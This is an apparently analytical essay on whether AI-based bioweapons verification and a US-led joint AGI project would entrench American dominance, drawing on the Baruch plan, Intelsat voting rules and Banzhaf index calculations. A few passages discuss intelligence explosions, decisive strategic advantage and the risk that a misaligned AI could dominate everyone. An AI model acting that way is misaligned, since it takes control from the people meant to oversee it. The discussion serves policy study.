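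CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that, at the August session, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. These daily reports do not mention the AI plan. By the end of August, negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described it as uncertain whether they could finish in the five remaining negotiating days, 7 to 11 December. Even if they do, the group that would discuss verification will not exist before 2027.

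Nobody has designed an American-led network, so the plan is poor evidence of what one would do, though it is better evidence of the questions other governments would ask.

### Russia, China and India

Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* reports that Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and wanted governments to negotiate it and write it into international agreements. The praise was surprising because Russia had spent years accusing the United States, without proof, of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. But it committed Moscow to very little, since there was no text to accept. In December Russia blocked the agenda of the convention's annual meeting, and at the 2026 talks it pressed for its own proposal that members declare their military laboratories abroad, which would mostly expose the United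 States.

China has not taken a position on the American plan in its main statements on the convention. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) told a UN committee in October that a verification mechanism was the best way to ensure compliance, and that China welcomed concrete proposals from all sides. He mentioned AI only in connection with chemical weapons, where China had hosted a training workshop. A Chinese policy paper from November 2025, quoted in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), called for a legally binding protocol. China seems to want verification through a treaty with the same obligations for everyone, rather than through a tool supplied by one member.

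India came closest to stating the objection outright. In August its delegates proposed that any verification arrangements apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties", according to CBW Events. Delegates at the same session discussed a new scientific advisory body for the convention. The United States alone did not join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the body's experts. Washington may have objected mainly to the reference to gender, but geographical balance helps spread knowledge, because scientists who serve on such a body take home an understanding of how others detect and interpret suspicious work.

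### Who would run the model

The AI system can see more than public information only if someone gives it secret data. CBW Events reads Trump's words as implying a shared system and asks whether governments would train it on classified material, which might then leak. It also warns that members might not trust a global system to judge them, because nobody can usually see how an AI model reached its result. The two problems make each other worse, because seeing the training data would help members check a surprising result, but a government that had supplied classified data would not let them see it.

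A system that used only public information would have a different bias. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites the convention's 2025 figures, which show that 74 of the 113 members that submitted a report kept it restricted. A model without access to those reports would examine the 39 more open members most closely. It would also tend to flag rich countries, which publish a lot of research and procurement data, and miss countries that publish little. The United States would probably be flagged often. This counts against the idea that any shared system must favour it, although the operator could correct for the bias and might do so only where it was convenient.

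Georgetown Security Studies Review expects some governments to resist a system that one country or company appears to control. It suggests a voluntary one-year trial that would use annual reports and public data and let governments answer any concern in writing before the matter goes further. The trial would publish summaries but not the code or the model. Withholding these might make cheating harder, but only the operator would then know what the model tends to miss. Letting experts from several regions test the model in confidence would be a better compromise.

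Some American analysts have made suggestions that would confirm other governments' suspicions. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) suggests that the chance to export American AI could keep Trump interested in the convention. Poorer members would receive tools for biomedical research and reporting, and the United States would gain a prominent export channel. This may be good advice for winning over the White House, and a health ministry without such tools would benefit, but its reporting would then depend on an American supplier.

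DiEuliis and colleagues recommend connecting public health networks to defence intelligence to make false or manipulated data easier to detect. This is technically reasonable, because an attacker would have to fool several independent sources at once. But after UNSCOM, a foreign government could hardly be blamed for refusing to send hospital data to a network linked to defence intelligence. DiEuliis and colleagues acknowledge that states may resist AI verification for fear of espionage and loss of control over their data.

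SIPRI and Lentzos (*Statement on Biological Weapons*, 2025) both doubt that AI can make up for missing institutions. SIPRI points out that the convention has no body to assess an AI finding, hear a challenge to it or decide how to respond. Without one, AI could simply give members more to disagree about. Lentzos wants governments to settle what verification is for before they choose the tools. Members would then decide together what the system should look for. If they chose the tool first, its supplier would already have made many of those decisions.

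### What American law allows

A company that hosts a network's data in the United States must obey American intelligence law as well as export law. The US Constitution limits surveillance at home, but Irion (2026) explains in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that it does not stop the government from intercepting foreigners' communications abroad. She names two legal authorities that allow this.

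Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can order American communications and cloud companies to hand over the communications of non-Americans outside the country. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but no judge approves individual targets. A target can be a foreign government, and agencies may seek information on weapons proliferation, which a bioweapons network would handle. Executive Order 12333 covers most other collection abroad and requires no court approval. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had collected users' data from American internet companies on a large scale.

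It is unclear how far Section 702 would apply to a stream of sensor readings, since Congress wrote it for communications. It much more clearly covers emails between the network's staff and its members. Keeping the servers in Europe would give limited protection if an American company ran them, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers that receive a valid legal demand to produce data they control, wherever they store it.

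President Biden issued an order in 2022 that requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate. It is still in force, but Irion doubts how much protection it offers under the present administration. The order also permits signals intelligence to counter weapons of mass destruction. Moving the data to China would not help either, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

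A UN body would have a stronger legal position than a ministry that rents cloud storage, because the 1946 convention that protects UN property also makes the organisation's archives inviolable wherever they are. The UN body could complain if a government read its archives, but it might never find out. Collecting less data would be safer. The UN's disarmament research institute describes early German work on an AI model that checks whether the bacteria in an industrial process still match their expected "fingerprint", while protecting the confidential details of the process (UNIDIR, 2026). An intelligence agency that broke into such a system would find much less to steal.

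### Replace or complement

Whether sharing information widens the American lead depends on what each member can do with it. In an invented example, Country A has its own satellites and intelligence service and would find a secret site with probability 0.6. Country B has neither and would never find the site on its own. Both join a network whose sensors find the site with probability 0.5, independently of A's own efforts.

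B has no sensors of its own. If both countries can use the network's alerts directly, B's chance of finding the site rises from 0 to 0.5. A misses the site only if its own sensors and the network both miss it, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so A's chance rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Both gain, and the gap between them halves from 0.6 to 0.3.

Now suppose that an alert is worthless until somebody confirms it, and that A can confirm 80 percent of correct alerts while B can confirm none. For a site that A could not have found by itself, the shared network gives A a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of finding it and gives B no chance. If A also keeps its original 0.6 chance of finding a site alone, its total chance rises to 0.76 and the gap between A and B widens. The shared sensors are now useful only in combination with A's national ones.

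| Situation | A's chance | B's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can use alerts directly | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.30 |
| Only A can confirm; A has no other way to find the site | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.40 |
| Only A can confirm; A also has its own sensors | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0 → 0 | 0.60 → 0.76 |
| A confirms 80 percent of alerts, B 32 percent | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0 → 0.16 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

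The last row gives the break-even point. If *a* is A's chance of finding the site alone, *s* is the network's chance, and *c* is the share of correct alerts that each country can confirm, then A gains (1 − *a*) × *s* × *c*<sub>A</sub> and B gains *s* × *c*<sub>B</sub>. The gap narrows if *c*<sub>B</sub> is larger than (1 − *a*) × *c*<sub>A</sub>, which here is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B can therefore narrow the gap by confirming about a third of the correct alerts, without matching A's intelligence service. It needs to confirm fewer if A's own sensors are better than in this example, because A then gains less from the network.

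Confirmation matters a great deal in biology because, as Fluegel notes, the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. Suppose a model monitors 10,000 laboratories, one of which is secretly making weapons. An excellent model might flag a guilty laboratory 90 percent of the time and an innocent one only 1 percent of the time. It would still produce about 100 false alarms, and any given flag would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right. A country that could not investigate further would learn almost nothing from the list, but the United States could compare it with intercepted messages and satellite images.

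Other parts of the American proposal look more like a replacement for national capabilities. Every member can already read the others' restricted annual reports, but few have the staff to study them in several languages. A shared tool that translated and compared the reports would let a small foreign ministry do what American analysts can largely do already. An early warning of an outbreak is also useful to a country with no spies, if it has a laboratory to test samples. The worldwide network that detects nuclear tests sends its members both data and finished analyses, though only some members can make full use of the data.

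An international inspectorate that confirmed alerts and reported to everyone would move the result back towards the first row of the table, but the convention has none. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but not a laboratory that is only under suspicion. Any member can easily ask another for clarification, but a guilty government can lie. If the United States supplied an AI system that flagged suspicious laboratories before members had agreed how to investigate them, it would probably gain more from the flags than almost anyone else.

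The calculation covers only success in finding the site. In Iraq, the United States also learned about military communications, which were not the subject of the inspections. Sharing alerts equally would not have given the other members any of that information. Preventing this kind of collection requires control over what the equipment can collect and who can open it.

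## Whether a joint project would make American dominance permanent

A joint project to build advanced AI could go wrong in a way that its members could never correct, whereas a supplier can restore access that it has cut off and a monitoring network can adopt stricter rules after a spying scandal. The project's goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If the first project to build AGI became far more powerful than everyone else, whoever controlled it might keep that power indefinitely. Other states fear that they would help pay for a project that gave the United States this power. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control.

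### How a short lead could last

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, sets out the argument step by step. Forethought is an Oxford research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The first step is that AGI could do AI research. Each generation of AI would help design a better one, and progress might accelerate sharply, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. This would end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

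The first project to build superintelligence could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly or disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could also stop others from building superintelligence. Forethought calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage, and this lead would qualify.

Whether a few months' lead could grow that large depends mostly on how fast AI improves. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill mentions the extreme possibility that algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a lead of *t* years gives an advantage of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. At MacAskill's extreme rate, a project six months ahead would have algorithms about 316 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency only doubled each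 year, they would be about 1.4 times as efficient. Efficiency is not military power, but the gap between these figures explains why people can disagree so sharply about how much the same lead matters.

Many experts take the fast case seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions about something nobody has observed, so they show only that the fast case is not a fringe view.

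Developers have to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority. The board would then control the AI systems and any successors they build. A joint project would have an international board, but its computers would be on some country's territory. MacAskill would put half of them in the United States, and he discusses the possibility that the American government would take full control of the data centres once AGI existed.

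The US government may already have some of the legal power it would need to seize a joint project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce materials. Read literally, the Act could let the government monopolise the computing power for frontier training, though it is disputed whether this would work in practice without Congress or the courts. A treaty could forbid a seizure, but a government with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking it.

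The last step in the argument is that nobody could undo American dominance. Dominant states have usually lost ground as others grew faster or copied their technology, and a project with superintelligence might be able to prevent both. The project could still choose to give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to.

All of this assumes that the developers can solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making the AI do what they want. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the developers fail, the AI might dominate everyone, including Americans. They also think that a race to build the AI first makes this failure more likely. A state deciding whether to join a joint project therefore has to consider the danger of a race as well as the danger of American control.

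### What merging projects would remove

Competing AI projects limit one another's power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if they merged. Rival developers have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct. They also compete to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project would have less reason to sell. It would probably also be closer to the American government, which can pay more attention to one project than to several.

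A merger that included foreign governments would also weaken the check that outside countries provide. A government can take over a private company, and if a government runs the project, other countries can threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless they receive the model weights. Forethought points out that such threats are less likely against a consortium of governments, because it would have more military and economic power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

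To join the project, the Netherlands would have to promise to supply chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, giving up its threat to withhold them in return for a say in how the project is run. The threat is most useful early on, because a project that already has enough chips can manage for some time without new machines. The say in decisions could last longer, but it would be worth little if the host stopped obeying the rules. Joining looks like a poor exchange for the Dutch unless they also get some physical control over the project, such as through the kill switches and split model weights in MacAskill's plan.

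The effects on racing are harder to predict. One Western project would end most of the racing between Western companies, although regulation might do much the same. Combining their computing power could also increase the lead over China, and a developer with a longer lead can pause for safety with less risk of being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the Western project's model weights or blockading Taiwan. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If its leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, pausing would also be politically harder. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence now, so presenting the merger as a contest could start a race.

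It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract more determined attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined.

Forethought's 2024 note calls the overall effect of centralisation very unclear but leans against it because it would concentrate power. A single project could promise to share access and accept oversight, but it could later drop those policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. According to the note, no plan seen so far had safeguards that seemed nearly strong enough. Its conclusion could change if only a merged project could keep its weights safe, or if regulation could not control racing between companies. The note also puts the risk of catastrophe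 from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept the rest of the analysis and still want a single project if it gave developers more time for safety.

They also suggest ways to stop any project from getting too far ahead. One is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.) This rule limits the gap however fast progress is. By contrast, a duty to share every model after six months would allow a 316-fold difference in efficiency at MacAskill's extreme rate of progress. Either rule would be hard to enforce against a government that owned the leading project.

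### What partners would add

The case for a joint project is much stronger if the United States would otherwise build AGI as a government project. A joint project would then not eliminate any independent American competitors, and its foreign partners would add checks that a national project lacks. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a national project might be made safer. Congress could create an expert board with binding authority over major decisions, and officials could plan in advance for an attempt by insiders to seize power. She takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea. These safeguards might protect Americans from their own government, but they would give foreigners no say.

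Forethought's plan relies on partners for this protection. Each government would fear losing power to the others, so it would insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, and most members having such a leader at once is much less likely than one member having one. MacAskill proposes nine founding members. If each had, for illustration, an independent 10 percent chance of being led by a would-be dictator, the chance of five or more such leaders at once would be less than 0.1 percent.

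But that figure applies only if taking control requires five governments. If one government can win most votes alone, or can occupy the data centres, the relevant risk is still 10 percent. Partners reduce the risk only to the extent that the project cannot proceed without their consent. Authoritarian movements also spread between democracies, so the risks are not fully independent.

MacAskill acknowledges that his plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI", and lists this among the reasons for the US to join. The objection is therefore correct about what his project would do. He defends the project by arguing that the likely alternatives also involve American domination, with fewer limits on it.

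### Comparing the alternatives

MacAskill compares his international project, a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, with three others.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits each country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a longer lead, with more time to pause | More bureaucratic; may fall behind; harder to keep secure |
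| Regulated private companies | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; perhaps better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| UN-led project | Easier to achieve; concedes less to authoritarian states; less at risk of Security Council deadlock | Weaker legitimacy; China more likely to stay out, raising the danger of a race or a war |

He tentatively prefers the international project to all three. He mainly worries that it would be such an unusual way to govern, that it might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and that it would concentrate power more than they would. The 2024 note, from the same organisation, considered much the same choice between one project and several, and leaned towards several.

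The table lists a longer lead as an advantage because it would let the project slow down at a dangerous moment, but that lead is also the main thing countries outside the project have to fear. Forethought expects such countries to consider stealing the weights, neglecting safety to catch up or even bombing data centres. It wants the project to offer them large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. Those promises would be hard to believe if the country making them would soon be strong enough to break them.

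The case against a UN-led project is partly practical, since Washington would have to give up a great deal of power. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by at least 100 million, while including all 8 billion adds only about another factor of ten. But being represented does not guarantee influence. A Canadian whose government the United States can always outvote has a representative but little power, and people outside the coalition have neither.

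### If progress is slower

Sceptics doubt that any project would gain a decisive lead, and Rendall and colleagues report several of their arguments. Even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, and organisations take time to adopt them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any important advance before the leader can exploit it. Forethought also lists an outcome in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope with AGI without much difficulty.

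Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI could quickly produce an army or transform an economy, since both need factories and raw materials. It is a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, because AI research happens largely inside data centres and does not depend on hospitals or ministries changing how they work.

The other sceptical arguments are more reassuring for China, which has nuclear weapons and capable spies, than for middle powers such as Canada. The United States could dominate Canada, which has no nuclear weapons, without being able to disarm China. Even if the sceptics are right that permanent control of the world is unlikely, a middle power could still depend on the United States for a long time.

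The calculation below uses invented figures to show how the choice of baseline and the speed of progress interact. Let *D* be the chance that the leading Western project gains a decisive lead, and *S* the chance that the American government alone then controls it. The risk of permanent American control is *D* × *S*.

| Arrangement | *D* | *S* | Risk with fast progress | Risk if *D* is ten times smaller |
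|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | 30% | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| Joint project | 40% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Regulated companies | 15% | 80% | 12% | 1.2% |

The joint project has the highest chance of a decisive lead because it pools the most resources. It is still safer for other states than the purely American project, as long as *S* stays below 75 percent. For it to be safer than regulated companies, *S* would have to be below 30 percent, which would require much stronger safeguards. If progress is slow, the order is the same, but the differences are so small that a government might reasonably choose based on cost and access instead. The calculation does not include the chance that a company or another country gains control.

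### The American offer of 1946

Rendall and colleagues trace proposals for an international AI monopoly back to American plans for atomic energy. In March 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, published a plan for international control. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a UN authority would own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous activity. Its plants would be spread across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The drafters had considered that a host might seize a joint project, and their solution was more even-handed than putting half the computers in one country.

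Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June. He would have left most mining to private companies, and he demanded swift punishment for violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting instead with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Washington found the proposal unacceptable because the United States would have had to disarm early.

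Much of the Soviet case against Baruch's plan concerned the order of events. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans could keep making bombs until they handed them over at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then leave, having given up very little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism. He said the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both at once. The Soviets later complained that the plan "postponed everything essential", according to a paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

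Moscow also expected to lose every vote. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling body would be "in reality, probably… American". In a speech reported in Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Gromyko warned of one-sided decisions by a majority whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count on. Most members of the General Assembly were indeed closer to the United States, according to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history. Admitting more such countries would not have helped Moscow, so the case supports the claim that open membership alone does not remove a leading power's control.

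The loudest quarrel was about the veto that lets each of five great powers block action by the Security Council. Baruch wanted no country to be able to veto its own punishment for atomic violations (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Gromyko replied that this would undermine the unanimity on which the Council depended (Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints a report of the speech). Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch greatly overestimated the veto's importance. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the voting rule. Similarly, a vote against the host of an AI project has little effect if nobody can enforce it.

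### Why the plan failed

In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Stalin's papers.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. American generals wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both Washington and Moscow were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Inspection was a deeper problem, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to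 bomb Soviet plants.

The fear of American dominance was well founded, but it probably did not decide the outcome. A fairer timetable would have answered the best Soviet argument, but it would not have ended Stalin's bomb programme. Governments that object to an AI project today may likewise have good arguments and want their own programme. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so any judgement of Stalin's motives is less certain.

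### What the atomic case means for AI

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although one American war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The United States also did not use those years to impose its rule. Some generals and intellectuals called for a preventive war, but the public was tired of fighting and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The case suggests that leaders overestimate how long a lead will last and do not always exploit it.

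It is only one case, though, and AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways. AI could help design better AI, while a bomb cannot improve its successors. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but nobody has identified a similar limit for AI. Private companies lead AI development, and outsiders find it harder to verify than nuclear work. These differences make a lasting lead more plausible for AI than it was for the bomb, and an agreement harder to enforce.

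The Soviet complaint about timing applies quite directly to MacAskill's plan. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and those with chip industries would promise to supply chips. The United States would accept the same ban, but the project would probably hire American companies to build the AI, and half the computers would be on American soil. Partners would give up their strongest leverage at the start in return for influence they might need years later. They could reduce the risk by supplying chips in stages and making each delivery only if the safeguards already promised were in place and working.

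MacAskill proposes that members replace the treaty with a permanent one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. He expects them to design better institutions with AGI's help. But if the decisive-lead argument is right, the weaker members would have no bargaining power by then. They would do better to settle the limits on the host's power before AGI arrives and leave only the less dangerous questions for later.

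## Votes and ownership

Voting rules are the most familiar way to limit a powerful member of an international body, and any treaty for a joint project would contain them. But a country's share of the votes may be very different from its power to decide. The closest historical test is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and on which MacAskill modelled his proposed AGI project. A rival proposal would let foreigners buy shares in the companies that build AGI, without creating a new organisation.

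### How shares turn into power

Weighted voting gives members votes in proportion to a measure such as investment or use. How much power those votes carry depends on the rule for passing decisions. Suppose member A has 52 percent of the votes, while B and C have 24 percent each. Under a simple majority rule, A can pass anything alone, and the votes of B and C never matter. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, A needs the support of B or C. A still has a veto, because B and C have only 48 percent between them.

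If a cap limits each member to 40 percent of the votes and the others share the excess equally, B and C rise to 30 percent each and can together outvote A. A double majority requires a majority of the members as well as a majority of the votes, so A needs one partner, as under the two-thirds rule, and keeps its veto.

The Banzhaf index measures these differences. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who showed in the 1960s that some members of a county board had votes but no power. The calculation covers every combination of members who might vote yes. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal passes with its vote and fails without it. The member's index is its share of all the decisive votes. Under the two-thirds rule, the winning combinations are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is decisive in all three combinations, while B and C are each decisive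 only in their pair with A. A therefore has three of the five decisive votes, or 60 percent.

| Rule | A's index | B's index | C's index | Can A block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Two-thirds of votes | 60% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Majority of votes and of members | 60% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Ordinary majority, votes capped at 40% | 33% | 33% | 33% | No |

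The index treats every combination as equally likely, although allies usually vote together. It also assumes that members obey the result.

### Intelsat's first rules

Intelsat allocated votes by each member's expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The choice of measure would matter at least as much for AI. If a project allocated votes by current share of compute, the United States would start with about 72 percent of them.

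The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave the United States 61.0 percent of the votes. Forethought gives the figure as 60.1, probably by swapping two digits. New members could take up to 17 percent of the total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61.0 to 50.6 percent, which is consistent with the minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports. A starting share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9, just below a majority.

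With that majority, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, provided enough other members turned up to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and prices, needed votes totalling at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's own. For some decisions about the first satellites, this margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

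The smaller number deliberately matched the combined 8.5 points of Canada, Australia and Japan, which Washington had insisted on bringing into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. The European founders held 30.5 points. If each group voted together, the United States needed Europe's agreement for the first 60 days, and after that the agreement of either group was enough. On the Banzhaf index of voting power, the United States and Europe started with 50 percent each and the other three countries with nothing. After 60 days the United States had 60 percent, Europe 20 and the other three 20.

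New members weakened Europe's position. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could get the 12.5 points it needed from other members without any European votes, even before the 60 days were up. Opening the membership reduced the American share of the votes but gave the United States more partners to choose from. This is fairly strong evidence that open membership does not remove a leading power's control.

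The treaty required the committee to try to decide unanimously, and it made most of its decisions that way. The voting rules could still have influenced those decisions, because members who know they will lose a vote have a reason to settle beforehand.

### An American manager

The United States also had an advantage that no voting index measures. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, cast the American votes and managed the whole system. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, ran the tenders and selected the contractors. The committee had to approve contracts worth more than $500,000, but it voted on proposals that COMSAT's staff had written. Members could vote on COMSAT's pay but could not replace it, because the treaty named it as manager.

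The treaty spread some of the technology. Members could use inventions from the joint contracts free of charge, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the rule excluded rockets. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, the manager had to try to divide the work among members roughly in proportion to their shares. This helped European firms only to a limited extent, because they first had to match more experienced American firms, and a proportional division would still have sent 61 percent of the work to the United States.

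European governments disliked this arrangement but had little bargaining power. They considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that their technology was not good enough. In an interview published by COMSAT History, Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators of the permanent agreement, says the organisation was "very much a creature of the United States". Whether and how to internationalise the organisation became a central issue in the later talks.

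The Europeans had obtained a promise of those talks in 1964. The first treaty was temporary, and the United States had to call a conference on permanent rules. The parties aimed to have the new rules in force by January 1970 but were three years late. The old rules continued to apply until then, so delay favoured the United States.

### The cap of 1973

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) contains the organization's permanent rules, which opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in February 1973. No governor, as board members were called, could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much their country used the satellites. The other governors shared any excess equally.

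A substantive decision passed if it had the support of either at least four governors together holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. On a board of about 20, a country with 40 percent of the votes therefore needed at least three partners with nearly 27 percent between them to pass anything. It needed three allies to block a decision that the rest of the board supported. If the other 19 governors had held equal shares, the American index would have been about 30 percent, down from 100 percent for ordinary decisions under the first treaty.

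The United States also lost its management role, which passed from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff in a transition that lasted until 1979. A new assembly gave every state one vote, though it mainly dealt with general policy. The agreement also included a procedure for members that wanted separate satellite systems, which the first treaty had ruled out.

The United States could have kept the old rules by refusing to sign the new agreement. The agreement could enter into force only if two-thirds of the members accepted it and those members held two-thirds of the shares, and the United States held more than half the shares.

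### Why Washington gave up control

The American government wanted a worldwide satellite network quickly. It was losing the space race and hoped the network would be an early success. It also wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built a private system and before new transatlantic cables took the business. Bargaining over permanent rules would have taken years. Forethought explains that the American negotiators expected to make promises about the later agreement in exchange for early control, and then tried to make the early period last as long as possible.

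Early control also mattered more than later control, because the most important decision, which kind of satellite to use, came early. AT&T preferred satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and mainly suited rich countries. The US government wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the Earth, because poorer countries and American troops could use them with simpler equipment. Intelsat chose those satellites, and by 1969 it covered every continent. After that, the United States had much less to lose from a smaller share of the votes.

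The allies probably gained from Intelsat too, if the alternative was a system that AT&T owned. They received a service, a return on their investment and some influence. But although Intelsat was fairer than that alternative, it still gave Washington most of what it wanted, including a near-monopoly for over a decade and more cultural influence in developing countries.

The United States could plausibly make a similar trade over AI. Early decisions would again matter a great deal, above all the decision about whose instructions the AI follows. The United States also depends more on its partners now. In the 1960s it needed foreign ground stations and agreement on radio frequencies but could build the satellites itself, whereas today it relies on TSMC's chips and ASML's machines. This could give allies a stronger bargaining position and win them a better deal, though Forethought notes that it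 could also slow negotiations.

The case against seems stronger. In 1964 people expected the American lead to shrink, so Washington was giving up control that it would probably have lost anyway. If AGI made the lead grow, later control would be worth more than early control, and trading it away would make no sense. The allies could also expect to build their own satellites, and Intelsat faced competition from national systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. But MacAskill's plan forbids members to train rival frontier models without permission, so they would have no alternative to use as leverage in the second negotiation.

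The US government has shown no interest in such a trade since it began rejecting global governance of AI in 2025, although it is willing to lead partnerships like Pax Silica. If it did agree to a joint project, its partners could write the cap into the first treaty and set a date for it to take effect automatically, instead of relying on a promise to renegotiate.

### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

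MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, divides the project's equity into four parts. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission and do not attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries could vote.

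Most decisions would need an ordinary majority, so the United States would make them alone. Its Banzhaf index would be 100 percent, and every other member's would be zero, no matter who bought the remaining shares. MacAskill intends this because he wants fast decisions and a plan that Washington might accept. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, he concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people. He assumes that the United States is essential to the project and would not join with less influence.

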